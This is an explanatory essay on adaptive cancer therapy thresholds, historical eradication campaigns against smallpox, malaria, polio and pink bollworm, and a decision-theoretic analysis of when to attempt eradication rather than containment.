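The fixed schedule does far better than the pilot's 50% rule because its short, frequent breaks keep the tumour close to its starting size. However, the modellers chose that schedule with complete knowledge of the tumour, which a doctor doesn't have, and the wrong fixed schedule can do as badly as the eight-month periods. Following PSA lets the doctor find a reasonable schedule for each patient without that knowledge.

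### Where to set the pausing threshold

In their 2022 analysis, Zhang and colleagues also tried to explain why 13 of the 17 men on adaptive therapy had progressed. They fitted a model of sensitive and resistant cells to the PSA records of both groups. They took the average rise in PSA before treatment, 1.56% a day, as the growth rate of sensitive cells, and the rise after continuous treatment had failed, 0.91% a day, as the rate for resistant cells.

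A difference in growth rate alone would not control the resistant cells. Sensitive cells growing at 1.56% a day double in about 44 days. Resistant cells growing at 0.91% a day increase by half in the same time, so their share of the tumour falls but their number rises. Their number falls only if sensitive cells actively suppress them.

The fitted model's best estimate was that one sensitive cell crowds a resistant cell as much as six resistant cells would. Zhang and colleagues had assumed a value of two before the trial. With a value of six, resistant cells decline whenever sensitive cells fill more than a sixth of the carrying capacity. In simulations with ideal timing, three or four cycles brought the resistant population close to zero, and the team thinks this may have happened in the four men who were still cycling.

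On this account, most of the other men were overtreated. The protocol required a scan to confirm that the tumour was responding or stable, and scans were done only every three months. Some men therefore stayed on abiraterone for weeks or months after their PSA had halved, in some cases until it was below a tenth of its starting value. In the simulations, restarting treatment late did almost no harm, but stopping late did a great deal because it killed the sensitive cells that were suppressing the resistant ones.

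The figure of six needs more support. Zhang and colleagues inferred it from PSA and did not count resistant cells in anyone's tumour. They assumed that both types of cell release the same amount of PSA. They also used one value for all the patients, an assumption they call "almost certainly incorrect". In the model, every man on continuous treatment would have done better with adaptive therapy, but this result is not an independent check because those men's records helped to set the model's values.

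Still, separate models support pausing treatment earlier than the pilot did. In Zhang and colleagues' simulations, stopping after a 20% fall in PSA gave longer control than stopping after 50%, and waiting for an 80% fall was worse. Zhang and colleagues told a reviewer that they had chosen 50% as the most practical threshold because a smaller fall would have meant more blood tests and appointments. *Conditional Success of Adaptive Therapy* shows that, where adaptive therapy works, control generally lasts longer the closer the pausing threshold is to the tumor's starting size, and that in some cases the mathematically best schedule has infinitely many breaks. No clinic can provide that schedule, and a PSA fall as small as 2% would be hard to tell from ordinary variation between tests.

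The threshold for restarting treatment matters less than the threshold for pausing it, which determines whether the patient gets a break at all. Raising the restarting threshold lengthens each break, and in the same model this usually helped, up to the tumor size that counts as progression.

### Patients for whom it fails

An earlier pause helps only if the tumour is crowded. In *Conditional Success of Adaptive Therapy*, adaptive therapy beat the maximum dose at every pausing threshold when the tumour started above 60% of its carrying capacity. Below 30%, it won only at certain thresholds. It lost at every threshold when the tumour started very small with a relatively large share of resistant cells. Treatment breaks let the sensitive cells in such a tumour multiply without slowing the resistant ones, so the total reaches the limit sooner. In the mouse experiment by Pressley, Cunningham and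 colleagues, animals with human lung-cancer cells died sooner on adaptive therapy than on continuous treatment, and their tumours also seem to have been uncrowded.

In the middle range, a small change in the threshold can also cause a large change in the outcome, because the tumour goes through a whole number of cycles before it progresses. A doctor who can't measure the carrying capacity or the resistant share can't reliably choose a threshold for such a patient.

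The pilot admitted only men whose PSA had halved on abiraterone, which excluded some unsuitable patients, including those whose tumours were mostly resistant cells. But a fall in PSA can't show how crowded a tumour is. One reviewer of the 2022 paper asked what percentage of all men with this stage of prostate cancer might benefit. Zhang and colleagues replied with a graph in which men on adaptive therapy did better whatever their estimated share of resistant cells. The graph covers only men who had already responded to abiraterone, and the shares were estimated from the same PSA records used to measure how the men fared.

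The location of resistant cells may matter too. If a tumour grows mainly at its edge, crowding can trap a few resistant cells in the interior, but not those already at the edge. West and colleagues describe models, based on records from melanoma patients, in which cells can switch between sensitivity and resistance. Adaptive therapy did better than standard treatment in these models, but the size of the advantage varied widely with how fast resistant cells became sensitive again and how fast sensitive cells grew.

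Most other cancers also lack a blood marker as good as PSA. Doctors would have to estimate the tumour's size from scans, which cost more and may be less accurate. The pilot has shown how much treatment a patient can receive while waiting for a scan.

### The randomised trials

Zhang and colleagues had planned to confirm the pilot with a randomised trial, but before they could, standard care changed to giving abiraterone earlier, while the cancer still responded to testosterone suppression. The Moffitt team then started a second adaptive trial in patients at that earlier stage. *A Phase 1b Adaptive Androgen Deprivation Therapy Trial* explains the reasoning behind it. The trials that led to the approval of abiraterone and similar drugs treated men continuously until their cancer progressed, which was necessary to show that the drugs were safe and effective but may not be the best way to use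 them.

ANZadapt is the randomised trial that comes closest to repeating the pilot. It assigns men to adaptive or continuous treatment with abiraterone or a similar drug, enzalutamide. The men have metastatic cancer that no longer responds to testosterone suppression, and few or no symptoms. Icon Cancer Centre's *ANZadapt* page gives the planned size as 168 people. Half were to come from Australia and New Zealand, where the cancer trials group ANZUP runs the study with Leiden University Medical Center in the Netherlands. A man who can't tolerate one drug may switch to the other, but according to ANZUP's *ANZAdapt Newsletter* (2024) he must keep to his assigned schedule.

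The trial has no published results yet. ANZUP's *ANZadapt* page lists it as "In Follow-up", the stage after recruitment, and Cancer Council SA's *Phase II Randomised Controlled Trial of Patient-specific Adaptive vs. Continuous Abiraterone* gives its expected end date as November 2027. Another randomised trial, ACTOv, applies adaptive therapy to ovarian cancer. West and colleagues mention plans for trials in melanoma.

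A standard formula indicates how large a benefit ANZadapt could detect. For an 80% chance of finding a difference at the usual 5% significance level, a trial with two equal groups needs about

31.4 / (ln h)²

progressions, where h is the ratio of the progression rates in the two groups. In the pilot, median time to progression was 2.3 times as long with adaptive therapy. If that is the true effect, and progression rates are steady over time, about 43 progressions are enough. If adaptive therapy makes control last one and a half times as long, the trial needs about 190, which is more than its planned number of patients. The gain from the 50% rule in the simulation above, from 355 to 442 days, would take about 650. ANZadapt should therefore be able to show whether the pilot's result was roughly right, but it could easily miss a benefit of the size that this model predicts.

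## Whether the last survivor can be reached

Doctors pause abiraterone because they don't expect it to kill every cancer cell. People fighting diseases and crop pests have sometimes had a better chance of eliminating their target. In the four campaigns below, they tried to eradicate a threat, and the results depended largely on whether they could find and reach the last few survivors.

| Target | Main tools | Years | Result | Part evolution played |
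|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallpox virus, worldwide | Vaccine, case searches, isolation | 1967–1977 | Eradicated | Almost none, because the vaccine worked against every strain |
| Malaria parasites, mostly outside tropical Africa | DDT sprayed indoors | 1955–1969 | Eliminated in some countries, not eradicated | Mosquitoes became resistant to DDT, and parasites to the drug chloroquine |
| Three types of wild poliovirus, worldwide | Oral and injected vaccines | 1988 to now | Types 2 and 3 gone, type 1 still spreading | Weakened vaccine virus regained the ability to paralyse |
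| Pink bollworm, in the United States and northern Mexico | Insecticidal cotton, sterile moths | 2002–2018 | Eliminated from the region | Refuges delayed resistance until the campaign could finish |

### Smallpox

Smallpox was an unusually easy target for eradication. According to *Smallpox in the Post-Eradication Era*, the virus infected only humans, so no animal could bring it back, and it never lay dormant in someone who had recovered. It caused a rash that anyone could recognise. A single dose of vaccine gave long-lasting immunity and left a mark on the skin, so even untrained staff could check that it had worked. Breman (2021) adds in *Smallpox* that nobody carried the virus without symptoms.

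Smallpox vaccination dates from the 1790s, but the disease was still common in much of Africa and Asia in the 1960s. In West and Central Africa and in India, health workers had given more vaccinations than there were people, yet smallpox still spread widely because much of the vaccine was bad. Breman reports that in 1967 at most 10% of the vaccine in use in affected countries met the World Health Organization's standards. Freeze-drying kept the vaccine stable in the heat, and a cheap two-pronged needle made it easy to give. By 1976, 96% of the batches tested were good enough, according to *Remarkable solutions to impossible problems* (Cohen, 2019).

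The World Health Organization (WHO) adopted eradication as a goal in 1959, and at first asked each country to vaccinate at least 80% of its people. Some countries got rid of smallpox this way. In others the virus kept circulating among the people whom vaccinators had missed. The intensified programme that began in 1967 gradually changed its approach to vaccinating around each case:

1. Field workers went from village to village looking for people with the rash.
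2. They isolated each patient at or near home, supplied food, and hired a guard to stay day and night until the scabs had fallen off.
3. They vaccinated everyone the patient had met since falling ill, then the neighbours, and then the residents of villages within five kilometres.
4. They warned health officials in the places where the patient had probably caught the disease and in those the patient had visited since.

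Smallpox symptoms took about two weeks to appear, which gave the teams time to find people before they could infect others. At one point 150,000 workers were searching in India, where anyone who reported an unknown outbreak could collect 100 rupees. Mass vaccination costs about the same whether a country has ten cases or ten thousand, but a programme that vaccinates around cases can put all its staff into the last few outbreaks. The campaign against rinderpest, a cattle disease and the second disease ever eradicated, also switched to vaccinating around cases in countries where mass vaccination had failed, according to *A Novel Integrated and Labile eHealth System*.

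One form of the smallpox virus killed about 30% of its victims and another killed fewer than 5%. The vaccine protected people against both, so attacking one form did not help the other spread, and Day and Read's dilemma did not arise. But the milder form did create a political problem, because governments that mostly saw mild smallpox had little interest in paying to eradicate it.

Reaching everyone sometimes meant using force. Cohen quotes an epidemiologist who worked in Bangladesh and described chasing people who ran and breaking down locked doors to vaccinate those inside. The last natural case of smallpox occurred in Somalia in 1977, and nearly every country stopped routine vaccination in the early 1980s.

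### Malaria

The Global Malaria Eradication Programme tried to stop transmission by spraying the inside walls of houses with DDT, an insecticide that keeps killing mosquitoes for months. *Some Lessons for the Future from the Global Malaria Eradication Programme (1955–1969)* (Nájera, González-Silva and Alonso, 2011) describes a mathematical model by George Macdonald that encouraged the planners. In the model, shortening mosquitoes' lives reduces transmission far more than reducing their number does.

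A malaria parasite needs roughly ten days inside a mosquito before the mosquito can infect anyone. If 90% of mosquitoes survive each day, about 35% live for ten days. If spraying cuts daily survival to 70%, fewer than 3% do. Halving the number of mosquitoes only halves the number that live long enough.

DDT-resistant mosquitoes had appeared in Greece in 1951, four years before the programme began. Its advocates took this as a reason to hurry, before the world lost its most effective tool. Their argument for eradication is coherent, but it requires another way to kill the resistant mosquitoes, and the planners gave up most of the alternatives. A regional director of UNICEF told its board that control was "a primitive technique". The planners stopped draining marshes, dropped measures against mosquito bites, and at first considered even antimalarial drugs redundant.

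The programme succeeded in 25 countries, according to *The Global Health System*, most of them fairly rich or on islands. It never made a serious attempt in most of sub-Saharan Africa. In 1969 the World Health Assembly, which governs the WHO, accepted that many countries would have to settle for control for the time being.

Resistance was only one reason the malaria eradication campaign failed. It made spraying less effective in some places, and in southern Mexico mosquitoes avoided contact with the insecticide, so they could survive even where DDT would still have killed them. Chloroquine resistance, which researchers confirmed in 1960, mattered more later, but it probably explains little of the failure because the campaign relied on spraying rather than drugs.

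Money was another reason. The United States, which had supplied more than 85% of the WHO's special malaria fund, stopped contributing in 1963. This greatly reduced the technical help the WHO could offer, although national programmes continued.

Weak health systems seem to have done the most damage. Nobody had a clear idea how to find the last cases. The WHO's experts suggested that a country could consider stopping general spraying once it had fewer than 0.5 cases per 1,000 people a year, a figure they later lowered to 0.1. They meant this as a guide to use alongside local judgement, but managers treated it as a rule. Even at the lower figure, a country of ten million people could have almost a thousand cases a year, any of which might start a new outbreak.

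Sri Lanka had been a model country where malaria specialists went to train, but its surveillance system failed to respond to four years of worsening figures from 1963 to 1967, and a large epidemic broke out in 1968. Nájera and colleagues blame the surveillance system and don't mention resistance as a cause there. The few poor countries that succeeded had good health services, which supports the same conclusion, although the comparison is not clean because their malaria was also seasonal and easier to stop. Still, better insecticides alone would probably not have rescued the programme.

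The retreat also did harm. Critics had warned in 1955 that people protected from malaria would lose their immunity and be in danger if the protection stopped. UNICEF and other agencies withdrew their support after 1969, and the oil crisis raised the price of insecticide. Severe epidemics followed in the Indian subcontinent and Turkey in the mid-1970s, though unusual weather also contributed. New mining and farming settlements in the forests of Brazil and Indonesia had large outbreaks. Settlers bought whatever drugs they could find, which helped drug resistance spread. From 1975 to 1994, foreign aid for malaria control was less than $20 million a year.

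Malaria did not return everywhere, however. *A sticky situation* describes the "unexpected stability" of elimination in countries that achieved it. Countries where spraying had suppressed malaria without ending it suffered most.

### Polio

The polio campaign has come much closer to success, with vaccination cutting cases by more than 99% since 1988. Wild type 2 virus last caused a case in 1999, and type 3 last appeared in 2012. Wild type 1 still circulates in Afghanistan and Pakistan, and the campaign's main vaccine has also become a source of the disease.

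The oral vaccine contains live poliovirus, weakened so that it very rarely causes paralysis. It multiplies in a child's gut and produces immunity there, which stops the child from passing on wild virus later. But the vaccine virus can also spread to other people. It soon dies out if most of them are immune, but if many children are unvaccinated, it can pass from one to another for months and accumulate mutations. Some of these mutations restore its ability to paralyse.

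Poliovirus mutates steadily enough for laboratories to estimate how long a strain has been spreading. According to *Update on Vaccine-Derived Poliovirus Outbreaks*, the stretch of genome they compare gains about ten changes a year. They classify a type 2 virus as vaccine-derived once it has six changes, which takes about seven months of spread, and a type 1 or 3 virus once it has ten.

Vaccine-derived virus isn't a resistant type, because vaccination still protects children against it. It bears on the fourth question that divides the two sides, where new variants come from, because here they come from the vaccine itself. More vaccination can still be the right answer, but only if it reaches nearly everyone. Vaccination is most dangerous when it reaches some children and misses many of their neighbours.

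By 2015, type 2 had caused more than 97% of the 686 vaccine-derived polio cases recorded since 2006, according to *Introduction of Inactivated Poliovirus Vaccine* (2015). Wild type 2 no longer existed, so it seemed the type 2 vaccine could now do only harm. Between 17 April and 1 May 2016, every country that used the oral vaccine switched to a version containing only types 1 and 3. The plan also added at least one dose of injected vaccine, which contains killed virus of all three types and so can't cause polio.

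The switch removed a source of new type 2 virus, but it also removed the best protection against the type 2 virus already circulating. The injected vaccine protects a child from paralysis but does not stop an infected child from shedding virus, as *Progress Toward Poliomyelitis Eradication* explains. A vaccinated child could stay healthy and still infect others. Planners knew that immunity would fall, and *Implementation of coordinated global serotype 2 oral poliovirus vaccine cessation* described how each year's newborns would grow up without exposure to live type 2 virus. The plan could work only if the remaining chains of infection died out before too many of these children accumulated. The chains did not die out in time, and Biya, Manu and colleagues (2023), in *Notes from the Field*, describe the build-up of susceptible children that followed.

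Health workers then had to fight type 2 outbreaks with live type 2 vaccine, which can start new outbreaks if a campaign leaves gaps. Since 2021 they have mostly used a redesigned version that is less likely to regain virulence. WHO (2026) gives the number of paralysed children:

| Type of poliovirus | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, to 11 August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wild type 1 | 12 | 99 | 52 | 18 |
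| Vaccine-derived type 1 | 134 | 11 | 3 | 23 |
| Vaccine-derived type 2 | 396 | 448 | 228 | 80 |
| Vaccine-derived type 3 | 0 | 4 | 15 | 9 |

Vaccine-derived type 2 caused about 70 cases a year before the switch and an average of about 357 a year from 2023 to 2025. Some of that increase may come from war and disrupted health services, which would have caused outbreaks anyway. But so far the withdrawal has clearly not achieved what its planners hoped.

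The 2026 figures understate the number of polio cases because many are recorded months late. The WHO had counted 112 vaccine-derived cases of all types in 2026, compared with 111 at the same point in 2025. In October 2026, health officials found vaccine-derived poliovirus type 1 in two paralysed infants in Syria, where civil war had left gaps in vaccination, according to CIDRAP's *Syria reports 2 polio cases in Deir Ezzor governorate*.

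Wild polio has got worse since August. Afghanistan had reported 50 cases for the year by early November, according to Herriman (2026), in *Polio*, and Pakistan had reported 11 by 1 December, according to Herriman's *Pakistan reports 11th polio case of 2026*. Together the two countries have already passed the 52 cases of 2025. The campaign aimed to stop wild type 1 during 2026 and type 2 outbreaks by 2028, according to WHO's *Statement of the Forty-fifth Meeting of the Polio IHR Emergency Committee* (2026). The first target is now practically out of reach.

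It had looked much closer in 2021, when the whole world recorded six wild cases. Three years later there were 99.

### The pink bollworm

Pink bollworm caterpillars feed inside cotton bolls, where they ruin the fibre and eat the seeds. In 1996 farmers in Arizona began planting Bt cotton, which is genetically modified to make a toxin from the bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis*. The toxin killed nearly every susceptible caterpillar, so any resistant ones would have had an enormous advantage.

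Regulators therefore required farmers to plant refuges of ordinary cotton. According to *A Primer for Using Transgenic Insecticidal Cotton in Developing Countries*, the minimum was 5% of the area of each Bt field, and 70% to 100% of fields complied, depending on the region. Ordinary cotton made up more than a quarter of Arizona's crop each year from 1996 to 2005, according to *Molecular Genetic Basis of Lab- and Field-Selected Bt Resistance in Pink Bollworm*.

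Refuges work well against this pest because resistance to the toxin is recessive, so a caterpillar survives on Bt cotton only if it inherits a resistance gene from both parents. Suppose one copy of the gene in 1,000 confers resistance. Only one caterpillar in a million then has two such copies. If a quarter of the cotton is refuge and there are four million caterpillars, about three survive on the Bt cotton and a million in the refuge. The three resistant moths almost certainly mate with susceptible ones, so their offspring inherit only one resistance gene and die if they feed on Bt cotton.

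With p as the share of gene copies that confer resistance and r as the share of cotton in refuges, p rises in each generation by about

p²(1 − r)/r

as long as resistance is rare. With a 25% refuge, p takes about 330 generations to rise from 0.1% to 10%. With a 5% refuge it takes about 50. At three or four generations a year, that is roughly a century in the first case and 15 years in the second. Without any refuge, every survivor of the first generation has two resistance genes, and so do all its descendants. The calculation assumes that moths mate at random and that every caterpillar in the refuge survives, so the exact times mean little, but it shows why the size of the refuge matters so much.

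Bt cotton and refuges kept the toxin effective but left bollworms alive. By one estimate in *Advances and Challenges of Using the Sterile Insect Technique*, the pest was still costing the American cotton industry $32 million a year. In 2002 the industry began a programme to remove it from the whole region. Its second main tool was releasing sterile moths, which had kept the bollworm out of California's San Joaquin Valley since 1968. Workers bred moths in huge numbers, sterilised them with radiation and dropped them from aircraft. A wild moth that mates with a sterile one has no viable offspring.

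Sterile moths become more effective as the wild population shrinks, so they are especially useful for finishing a campaign. Suppose that a field has 1,000 wild females, 1,000 wild males and 9,000 sterile males, and that each female who mates with a wild male leaves five daughters and five sons. In the first generation, one female in ten mates with a wild male, so the next generation has 500 wild females. If workers release another 9,000 sterile males each generation, the number of wild females then falls to about 132, then 9, and then almost certainly none. An insecticide that killed 90% of the moths in every generation would also leave 500 females after one generation, but about 60 would remain after four.

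Bt cotton had to come first because, in this example, the wild population shrinks only if sterile males outnumber wild ones by more than four to one. No factory could breed enough moths to do that against a full-sized infestation across several states. The two tools also complemented each other, since a moth that could survive the toxin was no better at avoiding sterile mates. Once sterile moths were plentiful, they could replace refuges as the source of mates for resistant survivors, so farmers could plant Bt cotton almost everywhere. According to *Managing Practical Resistance of Lepidopteran Pests to Bt Cotton in China*, the large releases in the southwestern states began in 2006. The US government declared the country's cotton free of the pest in 2018.

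In India, where farmers planted few refuges, pink bollworms became resistant to the original toxin, Cry1Ac, and to a second, Cry2Ab. Both toxins continued to work in the United States. In China, where the refuges were ordinary cotton plants scattered among the Bt plants from mixed seed, resistance to Cry1Ac rose slightly and then fell back. The countries also differ in climate, seed and farming methods, so the comparison can't show exactly how much the refuges contributed. But it agrees well with the theory, and the American campaign is a clear case in which tolerating some pests for ten years made it easier to remove them all later.

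### What it takes to finish

An eradication campaign has to be able to detect the individuals that remain. Anybody could recognise a case of smallpox, but poliovirus paralyses fewer than one in a hundred of the people it infects, so it can pass through a district without causing a recognised case. In 2025 the world had 52 cases of wild polio, but laboratories found the virus 760 times in sewage and in people without paralysis, including three times in Germany.

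The search for polio may also be getting weaker. Health workers report every case of sudden limp paralysis, whatever the cause, so that laboratories can test for poliovirus. The WHO had received about 53,300 reports by 11 August 2026, 17% fewer than at the same point in 2025. Slower paperwork may explain some of the fall. But if health workers are looking less hard, a low number of polio cases is weaker evidence than before that little polio remains.

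False alarms are also a problem at this stage. *Field Longevity of a Fluorescent Protein Marker in an Engineered Strain* describes how bollworm workers set traps baited with the scent of female moths, and how each wild moth caught set off a costly release of sterile ones nearby. The workers dyed the sterile moths to tell them apart, but one that lost its dye could be mistaken for a wild survivor, which would be less likely with a genetic marker because it is harder to lose.

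The threat must also have nowhere to return from. Smallpox had no natural reservoir, but laboratories still hold stocks of the virus that the World Health Assembly voted in 1996 to have destroyed by 1999. The polio campaign created a reservoir by using a live vaccine. Pink bollworms still live in Asia, so American growers have achieved only elimination and have to keep watching for them to return.

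Smallpox shows that one tool can be enough if no variant escapes it. Otherwise a campaign needs several, for the same reason that doctors combine drugs. The tools should also miss different individuals. A bollworm that resists a toxin can still mate with a sterile moth, but a child whom vaccinators never find gets neither the oral nor the injected polio vaccine. A third vaccine would not help that child, but a trusted local person might. Adepoju (2026), in *The Fight To Save What Polio Eradication Built*, describes a man in northern Nigeria who refused vaccination for his household until an Islamic leader from a nearby community had spent several days talking with him.

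Neighbouring countries have to act together, or they reinfect one another, which smallpox workers called "ping-pong smallpox". In the early 1960s the Pan American Health Organization divided its smallpox money across the Americas, although Brazil was the only country there that still had the disease, and this delayed eradication in Brazil. Three of Pakistan's polio cases in 2026 came from virus related to strains in Afghanistan, and the two countries now run their vaccination campaigns at the same time. But coordination is not enough if the plan is bad. The 2016 polio vaccine switch failed even though it was one of the best-coordinated actions in the history of public health.

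Paying for the last stage may be the hardest part, because the cost per case rises as cases disappear. The Global Polio Eradication Initiative has a 2026 budget of $786 million, according to its *Meeting of the Polio Oversight Board (POB)* (2025). Even this reduced budget is about $2.6 million for each child paralysed by polio in 2025. Adepoju reports that countries are now deciding which parts of the polio network they can afford to keep.

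Smallpox had the same problem on a smaller scale. Cohen describes how the Indian prime minister's enthusiasm rose during outbreaks and fell as cases declined, until the industrialist J. R. D. Tata stepped in at a critical moment. But the smallpox campaign was cheap, using about $100 million in donations and WHO funds from 1967 to 1979. Its director, Donald Henderson, thought that most affected countries had spent little more on eradication than they were already spending on control. The United States was paying $140 million a year to keep smallpox out, so it had a strong reason to help other countries eradicate it.

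## When to gamble on a cure

The smallpox campaign was a bargain, but in 1967 nobody could be sure it would succeed. Whether such a gamble is worth taking depends on its chance of success, how well people could live with the threat if they only contained it, and how much worse off a failed attempt would leave them.

### The threshold

Let E be the value of successful eradication, A the value of what is left after a failed attempt, and C the value of containment. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, it is worth pE + (1 − p)A on average. This is more than C when

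p > (C − A)/(E − A)

For a patient, the simplest unit of value is years of life. Suppose a cure would give 20 more years, a failed attempt one year, and containment three. The patient should then attempt a cure if its chance of success is above 2/19, or about 11%. If containment would give ten years, the threshold rises to 9/19, or about 47%.

The numerator, C − A, is how much worse off a failed attempt leaves the patient than containment would have. If the patient ends up no worse off, any chance of a cure is worth taking. According to Hansen and Read (2020), in *Cancer therapy*, oncologists long believed they were in this position, because they expected that shrinking a tumour as much as possible would delay its return even if it didn't cure the patient. But the theory of competitive release implies that a failed attempt can bring the tumour back sooner.

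### Cure or resistance management

Hansen and Read compare the two strategies for each patient using the probability that aggressive treatment will cure the cancer and the ratio of the expected time to progression under containment to the expected time if aggressive treatment fails. If the ratio is below one, the sensitive cells do more harm by producing resistant mutants than good by competing with resistant cells. Aggressive treatment is then better, because it offers a chance of cure and a longer expected time to progression even if it fails. If the ratio is above one, the patient has to choose between the chance of a cure and the longer expected time to progression that containment offers over failed aggressive treatment.

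Hansen and Read locate the boundary between the two choices by assuming that death soon follows progression, that a cure restores a normal lifespan, and that side effects are negligible. Their formula is then equivalent to the threshold rule, and its answer depends heavily on the patient's age. If patients live one year after a failed attempt at a cure and three years under containment, a child who would live another 70 years if cured should accept a 3% chance of success, while an elderly patient with five years of natural life left should want at least 50%.

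In their model, aggressive treatment kills every sensitive cell at once, and the patient is cured only if the resistant cells then die out by chance. At Bozic and colleagues' melanoma rates, a single resistant cell's descendants die out 13 times in 14, so the descendants of R cells all die out with probability (13/14)^R, ignoring crowding. This is about 11% for 30 cells and 48% for ten. The patient with three years under containment should therefore gamble if the tumour contains at most 30 resistant cells, and the patient with ten years if it contains at most ten. If it contains thousands, a realistic attempt at a cure needs a second drug.

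The choice is hardest for patients who would do well under either strategy. In Strobl and colleagues' model, a high rate of cell death makes a cure more likely but also makes containment last longer, so a failed attempt at a cure loses the patient more time.

### The same average, different lives

The threshold rule compares averages, but patients may care about more than the average. A gamble with a 20% chance of living 20 years and an 80% chance of living one year averages 4.8 years, so the rule treats it as equal to a certain 4.8 years. Yet some parents of young children would refuse that gamble, while other patients would gladly take it.

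Many patients seem to like such gambles more than their doctors do. *Incorporating risk preferences of patients in the valuation of immune checkpoint inhibitors* (Zaim, Redekop and Uyl-de Groot, 2023) describes a survey that offered 84 lung cancer patients and 96 physicians a choice between a fixed survival time and a treatment with which some patients live much longer and others die sooner. The variable treatment appealed to 65.5% of the patients and 40.8% of the physicians. It gave 30 months on average, but patients on the whole preferred it unless the fixed treatment gave at least 41.6 months. The physicians' threshold was 29 months. The review describes the patients as willing to give up 38.7% of average survival, but a drop from 41.6 months to 30 is 28%.

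The survey estimated that the patients valued x months of life in proportion to x^1.39, so doubling survival more than doubled its value. In the earlier examples, this exponent lowers the thresholds from 11% to about 6% and from 47% to about 37%. For a cautious patient who values life in proportion to the square root of its length, the thresholds rise to about 21% and 62%. Two patients with the same tumour could therefore reasonably make opposite choices.

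Preferences for very small chances are harder to interpret. *Therapy Preferences in Melanoma Treatment* cites an older study in which 53% of cancer patients, but only 20% of oncologists, would accept aggressive treatment for a 1% chance of a cure. If a cure gives 20 years of life and failure gives one, the threshold rule would support that choice only if containment offered less than ten weeks beyond that one year. Some patients may value hope itself, but hope can also mislead them. *Cost-effectiveness, pharmaceutical pricing and the value flower* describes a patient who spends her remission in medical school instead of with her family, and regrets it when she learns that she will soon die. Zaim and colleagues conclude that the evidence for counting hope as a benefit is not yet strong.

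### How a trial can hide the patients it cures

Which strategy looks better in a clinical trial can depend on how researchers summarise survival. In a hypothetical trial, aggressive treatment cures 20% of patients, who then live 20 years, while the cancer progresses after one year in everyone else. Under containment, it progresses after three years in every patient.

| Measure | Aggressive treatment | Containment |
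|---|---|---|
| Median time to progression | 1 year | 3 years |
| Free of progression after 2 years | 20% | 100% |
| Free of progression after 5 years | 20% | 0% |
| Average time free of progression, if the trial stops after 5 years | 1.8 years | 3 years |
| Average time free of progression over 20 years | 4.8 years | 3 years |

The median would be the same if the cured patients had lived only 13 months, so it doesn't show that anyone was cured. Even the average makes containment look better unless the trial runs long enough to count the years that a cure adds.

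Hansen and Read found a similar reversal when they simulated 5,000 patients under each strategy. At one mutation rate, the median time to progression was about the same for both. Containment did better after three years and worse after five and ten. They recommend choosing a measure based on how much patients value a cure compared with a delay. This problem matters less for the prostate cancer pilot, because doctors didn't expect continuous abiraterone to cure anyone.

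### Risk that builds up

Containment has to work every year. With a 2% yearly chance of catastrophic failure, the probability of getting through 35 years without one is 0.98^35, or about 49%.

This risk lowers C, and the longer people need containment to last, the more it lowers it. The patient who would have had ten years under containment loses about one year on average, so the threshold falls from 47% to about 42%. A society planning for a century loses much more. In the table below, successful eradication gives 100 safe years and a failed attempt gives ten. The value of containment is the expected number of years, out of 100, up to and including the year it fails.

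| Yearly chance that containment fails | Chance of lasting 35 years | Value of containment | Attempt eradication if its chance of success is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 97% | 95 years | 95% |
| 1% | 70% | 63 years | 59% |
| 2% | 49% | 43 years | 37% |
| 5% | 17% | 20 years | 11% |

The yearly risk may also change. It rises in a contained tumour as resistant cells accumulate, and it can rise in public health when people stop paying attention, as they did in Sri Lanka before the malaria epidemic of 1968.

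### Waiting for better tools

Containment also buys time in which someone may invent a better way to eradicate the threat. If a decisive tool arrives with probability g each year and containment fails with probability h, the chance that the tool arrives first is about

g/(g + h)

With g at 5% and h at 2%, this is about 71%. If a failure of containment is as bad as a failed attempt, and living with the threat does little harm in the meantime, an attempt today is worth making only if its chance of success is above about 71%. With g at 1%, that threshold falls to about 33%. If the new tool would work only half the time, both figures halve.

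The order of the strategies also matters when waiting for better tools. Doctors can contain a tumour first and attempt a cure later, which Hansen and Read suggest when a patient's immune response is likely to improve. The reverse order may not work. West and colleagues point out that a failed cure may leave too many resistant cells and too few sensitive ones for containment, so the patient has to choose at the start.

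Malaria experts have in effect chosen to wait. An advisory group concluded in WHO's *Malaria eradication* (2019) that eradication was worth pursuing but far off with existing tools. The group asked for more investment in new tools but declined to set a date or a price for eradication. Even if countries used existing tools much more widely, about 11 million people in Africa would still have malaria in 2050, according to Devex's *Is it still too soon to assign an end date for malaria*.

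However, waiting can make eradication harder. *Possible Paths to Measles Eradication* warns that gaps in immunity are growing among older age groups, whom childhood vaccination doesn't reach. Existing tools may also become less effective, which was the argument for hurrying to use DDT in 1955. The formula for waiting assumes that the threat will be no harder to destroy when the new tool arrives than it is now.

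### Why danger cuts both ways

Greater danger lowers C, because it makes containment less attractive. It also lowers A, because the survivors of a failed attempt are dangerous too, and more of them may be resistant. A more dangerous threat therefore does not necessarily strengthen the case for eradication.

Suppose the patient who would live 20 years after a cure, ten under containment and one after a failed attempt has an infectious disease. If a contained infection takes four years of life from other people, C falls from 10 to 6 and the threshold drops from 47% to 26%. If a failed attempt also breeds a resistant strain, like the streptococci that killed Mr X's wife in Fleming's story, and that strain takes 11 years from other people, A falls from 1 to −10. The threshold then rises to 53%, higher than when the disease threatened only the patient.

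In general, greater danger strengthens the case for an attempt only if C falls by more than (1 − p*) times as much as A, where p* is the original threshold. In the example, C would have had to fall by about 5.8 years, but it fell by only four. The condition is strictest when the threshold is low. If p* is 5%, C must fall by more than 95% as much as A.

The decision to attempt eradication therefore depends on whether a failed attempt would leave survivors much worse than the contained population would have been, and the danger of the threat is not enough to settle it.

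### The economics of eradicating a disease

The economist Scott Barrett, in *Eradication versus control*, treats eradication as an investment. Barrett calls the permanent saving on vaccination a "dividend".

Smallpox eradication was worth about $1.35 billion a year to the world. At a 3% discount rate, a permanent benefit is worth about 33 times its yearly value, or $45 billion in this case. International funding for the campaign was about $100 million, so Barrett puts the ratio of benefit to cost at about 450 to 1. Barrett's earlier paper, *Global Disease Eradication*, gives about 90 to 1. If failure would have wasted only the money, the campaign was worth attempting if its chance of success was above about 0.2% on the first estimate, or 1% on the second.

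A failed eradication programme can do harm beyond the money spent. The malaria programme cost more than $2 billion, according to Miller, Barrett and Henderson in *Control and Eradication*, and people who had lost their immunity suffered when spraying stopped. Barrett adds that the programme's failure made governments reluctant to support the smallpox campaign.

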